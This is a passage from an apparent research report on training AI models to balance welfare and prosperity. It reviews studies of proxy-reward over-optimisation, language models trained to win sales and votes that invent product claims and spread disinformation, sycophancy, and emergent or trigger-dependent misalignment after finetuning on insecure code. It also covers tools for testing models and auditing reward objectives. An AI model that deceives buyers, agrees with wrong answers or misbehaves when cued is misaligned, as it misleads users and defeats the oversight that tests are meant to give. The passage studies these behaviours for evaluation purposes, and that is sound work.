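| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy made the true reward much worse in every setting, even though the two were positively correlated under the reference policy. For insulin, the χ² penalty recovered most of the gain from training on health itself.

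The KL penalty on actions did not help the patients. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but repeated many times it leads to dangerous blood sugar levels. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches can catch this build-up. An economic adviser that favoured slightly longer working hours in every answer could do similar damage if people kept following its advice.

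The table shows results at the penalty strength that worked best for each method. A developer who can't measure the true objective wouldn't know which strength that was. The formula suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but r is also hard to estimate without true scores for at least a sample of behaviour. The penalty can limit improvement too. In the pandemic simulation, training with it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. If the reference model already neglects welfare, staying close to it preserves some of that neglect.

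### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models optimise for success with an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Sales are a narrow measure of prosperity, and buyers' welfare depends partly on whether the pitch is true.

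For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most characters preferred. In text feedback, the other method, it also learned to predict their comments. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source throughout.

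El and Zou then compared the models with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales contests and 54.9% of elections. Qwen won 57.5% of contests for likes, but only 50.5% of sales contests. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content and flagged the following shares:

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
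| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the model (Llama or Qwen) originally didn't say what a watch case was made of. After text feedback, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone.

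The effects are smaller than the paper's headline figures make them seem. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches in 1,024, with almost no gain in sales, so it's hard to describe the rise as a trade-off for higher sales.

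The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, and the populism check looked for phrases such as "the system is broken", which some candidates might sincerely use. Human labels agreed well with most of the checks on a sample of 100 messages, though the check for unsafe encouragement missed more cases. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models finetuned on randomly chosen messages, so finetuning itself may explain part of the change.

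A repeat of the experiment described the audience by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again learned to win. Compared with the untrained models, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0%, populism by 19.3% and disinformation on social media by 9.2%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. So the rise in harm depends partly on the audience.

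The gain in sales carried over to real people. In a survey of 38 participants, the trained Llama model's pitches won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The statistical test treated these choices as independent even though each person made many, so the result is less certain than its p-value implies. El and Zou suggest the harm might be reduced if people notice and punish invented claims, but the survey didn't test whether they would.

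This is evidence about optimising one measured goal, since nothing in training rewarded honesty. Adding a good welfare score might have prevented much of the harm, but only if the score fell when the model made up a material.

### When both scores make the same mistake

The welfare score could come from asking buyers how satisfied they are a month after the watch case arrives. The invented claim about silicone would then probably raise sales and lower satisfaction, so the combined score would discourage it. But if the welfare score comes from asking people how much the pitch appeals to them, the false claim could raise both scores, and the combined score would then reward it.

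The first calculation can show how much this matters. Keep the correlation of 0.9 between true welfare and true prosperity, and give each score a normal error with half the standard deviation of the true value. The table shows what share of the maximum expected welfare the developer gets by choosing the answer with the highest score:

| Score used | Separate, independent errors | One shared error |
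|---|---|---|
| Prosperity only | 80% | 80% |
| Welfare only | 89% | 89% |
| Sum of both | 92% | 87% |

Choosing by the sum of the two scores is better for welfare than choosing by the welfare score alone if their errors are independent, but slightly worse if they share an error. Even with a shared error, the sum protects both measured goals from neglect, since choosing by the welfare score alone would get only 80% of the maximum for prosperity. But the two scores no longer correct each other's errors, which was part of the case for the proposal.

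A shared error also makes the results look better than they are. If the developer picks the answer with the highest sum of its two scores from a thousand answers, its welfare score overstates its true welfare by an average of 0.39 standard deviations when the errors are independent, and 0.74 when they are shared. Both scores would be high, so their agreement would seem to confirm that the answer is good.

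A single language model that scores answers for both goals could easily produce errors like this, for example by giving confident writing higher marks on each. A single group of raters who see only the pitch could too. Asking more people to read the pitch wouldn't expose the invented silicone, but checking how many customers return the case might.

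## Does a model trained on both goals keep to both in new situations?

A model finetuned on a mixture of welfare and prosperity examples may balance both goals on questions like those in training without doing so elsewhere. Finetuning may have given it a broad tendency to weigh both goals, which it would also apply to a hospital's purchasing or a family's budget. Or it may have learned separate habits, such as protecting health in policy memos and maximising revenue in business plans. A test that resembles the training data can't show which of these it learned. Researchers don't appear to have studied this with welfare and prosperity, but they have mixed other kinds of training data and checked how the models behaved in new situations.

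### Adding a skill without side effects

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) studies how to teach a model something new without changing its behaviour in other ways. In one task, the researchers finetuned a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it.

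The training examples fit two rules equally well, confirming correct answers and agreeing with the user. These rules conflict when a user gives a wrong answer, and the training data contained no such case. The finetuned model got better at mathematics, including remainder problems, which weren't in the data. But it also confirmed users' wrong answers more often, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This effect was strongest in mathematics and extended to capital cities and medical advice.

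The other task involved emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on everything else. This was a controlled stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful in others.

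In both tasks, the researchers had a limited set of alignment examples, which show the behaviour they wanted to keep. For the medical task, these were about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers. For the mathematics task, they were conversations in which the assistant corrected users who were wrong about capital cities. The researchers compared seven ways of using such examples:

| Method | How it works |
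|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on both kinds of example, sometimes with extra weight on the alignment examples |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's predictions on the alignment examples |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in the model's internal activity on those examples |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each training step that lies along the alignment examples' gradient |
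| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the main task |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the parameter changes onto directions linked with earlier safety training |
| O-LoRA | Keeps the parameter changes for the two kinds of data at right angles |

Mixing in the 300 answers without extra weight made the medical model behave slightly worse on other subjects. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The other methods had a similar trade-off, and the KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations. In the mathematics task, gradient projection looked best, but results varied so much across six training runs that the ranking is uncertain.

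### How far the alignment examples carried over

The effect of the alignment examples depended heavily on their subject. Only corrections about divisors stopped the mathematics model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors. In the medical task, a more varied set of safety examples worked better than the original 300 answers.

Azarbal and colleagues studied this with a toy problem. They taught a small model to name a colour, given a point and a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, such as "happy". The model learned the change, but its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added examples with one word from another category, such as foods, the model mostly recovered its accuracy on that word only. Adding examples with five words from one category sometimes restored accuracy in other categories too.

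Negative emotions were the hardest category to restore, and random strings of letters were the easiest. This is probably because "sad" is close to "happy", so the new rule spread to it most strongly. If welfare and prosperity work the same way, a model trained to raise profits would be most likely to neglect welfare in closely related subjects, such as wages and working hours. Adding examples about a more distant subject, such as vaccination, might do little to prevent this.

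### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Mixing sometimes appears to work. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

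The researchers then asked matching questions with a connection to the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Neither question is about recipes, so the model had learned to misbehave more generally when something in the prompt resembled the harmful examples, not just to poison fish dishes.

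The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, then tested them on general questions with and without a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Without the prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, so results from one mixture are weak evidence about another.

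Training on good examples afterwards was more effective. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary chats. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and almost never without it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training loss either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by learning what to do in particular contexts. Mixing in good data weakens the general change but can leave the context-specific behaviour in place. A model trained on two good goals could likewise learn to follow each goal only in certain contexts. Suppose half the conflict cases favour welfare and half favour prosperity, and that 95% of the welfare cases mention health but only 5% of the prosperity cases do. A model could choose the right goal 95% of the time by checking whether the question mentions health.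 It would fail when the cheaper option was the right answer to a health question, or when a pricing question involved serious hardship.

To avoid this, the developer could include cases favouring each goal in every subject and format. A welfare model trained with labels that name the goal, as in Shapiro's dataset, could also learn to care about suffering mainly when a prompt contains the words "Reduce suffering". Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect answers. The instruction was meant to stop the dishonesty from spreading, but when they repeated it later, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself.

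Including written reasoning in the training answers may make behaviour depend less on such cues. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, doing so reduced the rate under the original instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%.

These experiments used small-scale imitation training, not reinforcement learning, and their deliberately harmful data may stand out to a model more than the difference between two respectable goals. The OpenAI model trained on fifteen traits improved on most evaluations outside its training data, which suggests that varied data can produce a broad disposition. But Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. So a developer can't assume that a model that gives balanced advice in chat will also make balanced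 decisions as an agent.

### Building conflict cases

When welfare and prosperity favor the same answer, the developer can't tell which goal the model learned. The developer therefore needs cases where the two goals conflict, and should score them separately. If these cases make up 5% of a welfare test and count towards the same total as the rest, a model that learned only the prosperity goal can still score 95%.

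Each conflict case needs one option that is better for welfare and another that is better for prosperity. It should describe their effects with facts, such as hospital admissions and income. The question shouldn't use the words "welfare" or "prosperity", since the model may have learned to respond to those words. The developer also needs some agreement cases, where one option is better for both goals, to check that the model understands the facts. If the model rejects that option, its answers to the conflict cases may reflect confusion rather than values.

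The healthier option should sometimes be to approve something and sometimes to refuse it. Otherwise, a model that tends to refuse could appear to favor welfare. The order of the options should also vary, in case the model tends to choose whichever comes first.

### Estimating the exchange rate

The next step is to keep the welfare at stake constant and raise the cost to prosperity, as Baines and colleagues did with crew prices in Dispatch. For example, the developer could describe a series of polluting plants that cause the same illness but bring in more and more income. A simple model of the answers is:

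P(healthier option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × ΔW − c × ΔP)))

Here ΔW is the welfare gained by choosing the healthier option, and ΔP is the prosperity given up. The developer estimates a, b and c from the model's choices. The ratio b/c is the exchange rate, the amount of prosperity the model will give up for one more point of welfare. The constant a measures any fixed preference for the healthier option, such as a general reluctance to grant permits.

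Suppose that 4 points of welfare are at stake and the model switches to the more prosperous option when the cost reaches 6 points. It may seem to value a point of welfare at 1.5 points of prosperity, but this result alone can't separate the exchange rate from a fixed preference. The developer has to change the amount of welfare too. This table shows how often two invented models would choose the healthier option. They behave identically with 4 points of welfare at stake, but not with 8:

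| Prosperity given up | Either model, 4 points of welfare | Exchange rate of 1.5, 8 points | Fixed preference, 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | 50% | 99% | 82% |
| 8 | 18% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 82% | 18% |
| 12 | 1% | 50% | 5% |

When the welfare at stake doubles, the switching point of the model with an exchange rate of 1.5 also doubles, from 6 to 12. The other model switches at 8, because it has a fixed preference worth 4 points of prosperity and gives up only another half point for each point of welfare. If that fixed preference is really a reluctance to grant permits, it could disappear or even favour prosperity when the healthier choice requires an approval.

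If the model chooses the healthier option about half the time regardless of cost, it may be choosing at random, which the contradictory labels in Dispatch would encourage. If it chooses the same option at every cost tested, it either strictly prioritizes one goal or has only one, and the developer should try more extreme costs.

The developer needs many different cases at each cost. With 200 independent cases, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Asking the same question 200 times would measure one case precisely but give very little information about the others.

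### Changing the situation

The developer can then repeat the test in situations that training didn't cover. These should include new subjects, such as ventilators or school timetables, and new scales, such as a single household. They should also include new formats, because the model may behave differently in an email, a spreadsheet and a purchasing system. If the exchange rate is 1.5 for polluting plants and 0.4 for ventilators, the model hasn't kept the same trade-off, even if it gives some weight to both goals each time. This comparison is valid only if a point of welfare means the same thing in both settings.

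Changing one feature at a time is best, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their sea-related questions. If most welfare examples in training were policy memos, the developer could present the same ventilator choice as a memo and as a purchase order, with identical prices and risks. A difference in the model's answers would then come from the format.

It is hard to know which features to vary. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who hasn't seen the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the triggers, and searching through all possible triggers may be impractical. A developer with access to the data can at least look for words and formats that predict which goal an example favours.

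The developer should give the same test to the original model and to a copy finetuned on unrelated data. An exchange rate of 1.5 isn't evidence that finetuning worked if the original model had the same rate. Testing copies trained on only one of the goals would also show how far the rate can move in each direction.

### Comparing words with actions

The last step is to ask the model how it makes these trade-offs, then give it real tasks. Its answer might put a point of welfare at 1.5 points of prosperity, while its choices about ventilators imply a rate of 0.4 when it controls the purchasing system. In Dispatch, models that gave similar accounts of the charter made very different decisions, so the stated rate can't replace one measured from the model's choices.

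The questions and tasks should be in separate conversations, because a model that has just explained that patient safety matters most may act more consistently with that statement than it otherwise would. The tasks should also look like ordinary work, since a model may answer more carefully when a question looks like an ethics test.

### Tests of colliding values

Researchers have already automated the writing of conflict cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 random pairs of these values and asked language models to write requests that would make each pair conflict. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.

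Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible kinds of answer, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then matched the models' answers to these descriptions. In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between five OpenAI models to find problems in OpenAI's published model spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five, judged whether the models' answers complied with the spec. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and 9.7% of those where they disagreed a lot. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the spec, where satisfying one principle meant breaking another.

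In one scenario that closely resembles a choice between welfare and prosperity, a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One model emphasised social equity and another prioritised the market, and the judges found that both had broken the spec's rules on objectivity. Some models also expressed "business effectiveness" up to 4.5 times as often as others.

The method could supply many conflict cases for the test above, but it doesn't measure an exchange rate, because it never varies how much is lost by favouring a value. It also doesn't compare what models say about their values with how they act on them. Because it looks for disagreement between models, it can miss mistakes they all share. Its judgments of compliance are also uncertain, since pairs of judges agreed only 68 to 77% of the time.

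### Scoring flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes closer to measuring the two goals. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including financial stability, happiness and health. Some questions have a correct answer. For the rest, a language model playing an expert, such as a financial professional, scores the advice. Language models playing experts in other areas also score it if they rate it as relevant to their area.

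The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, so that a very low score in one area pulls down the total. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 for finances, 83 for health and 68 for happiness, but only 43 for faith. The ordinary average of its seven scores is about 73, so the geometric mean lowered its total by less than two points, though a score near zero would have lowered it much more.

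The averages also hide conflicts. A model could score well in both finance and health by giving excellent advice in each area that ignores the other. The experts from other areas don't fully solve this, because they look only at the answer to decide whether their area is relevant. If advice about a second job never mentions sleep, the health expert may not score it at all. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

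In the benchmark, financial stability means a person's own security, not a society's prosperity. It also leaves out wider economic effects such as job losses. More than three quarters of the original questions had fixed answers, many of them from existing exams, but a model can know a lot of anatomy without giving any weight to a patient's health.

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) have since revised their benchmark in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They cut it to 807 questions after an expert panel found that the mix was unbalanced and some questions were too abstract or culturally sensitive. They then scored 20 models by both a general standard and a Christian one. The average score was 78 under the general standard and 61 under the Christian one, with a drop of 16 points for finances but only 5 for health. Grok 4 shared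 first place under the general standard, and Qwen3 235B came first under the Christian one. A high score therefore depends heavily on which idea of flourishing the judges apply.

Both versions test single answers, although people often discuss a decision over many messages. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses 48,540 simulated conversations to test ten models on subjects including financial decisions, autonomy and emotional dependence. These conversations are closer to ordinary use, but simulated users can't show whether anyone's life improves. Hilliard and colleagues point out that this would require following real people over time.

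### Finding what training rewarded

When a model fails these tests, the developer may want to know whether the training signal rewarded the wrong thing. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a tool for this called Obj-Disco. It uses copies of the model saved during training to build a short list of weighted objectives that together predict the reward.

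Obj-Disco first finds questions where its current list of objectives predicts the reward badly. A language model looks at how the answers to these questions changed during training and suggests objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length". Obj-Disco picks the suggestion that most reduces the prediction error. Other language models check that they can score answers consistently from the objective's description, and Obj-Disco checks that the scores follow a predictable trend over training. It repeats these steps until the list is long enough.

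In a test of the lists, new models trained on the discovered objectives earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on that reward itself. In one case, a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also rewarded being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective of this kind in 58.8% of 34 trials, while prompting a language model to identify the objectives in a single step never found one.

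It still missed the problem in about four trials in ten. The harmful objective had a weight of only 0.08 in one list, so a list can predict most of the reward without including it. People also found the tool's examples hard to interpret. They picked the right objective out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The tool is expensive to run and relies on language models as judges, which may share the reward model's biases.

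Obj-Disco could help a developer discover that a combined welfare and prosperity score mostly rewards confident writing. But it would have trouble telling the two goals apart if training used only cases where they agree. Suppose every answer that improves health also raises income by a matching amount. Once the tool has listed either "improve health" or "raise incomes", adding the other doesn't reduce the error further, so the tool may leave it out. To tell the goals apart, the developer would need to include answers that improve health but lower income.
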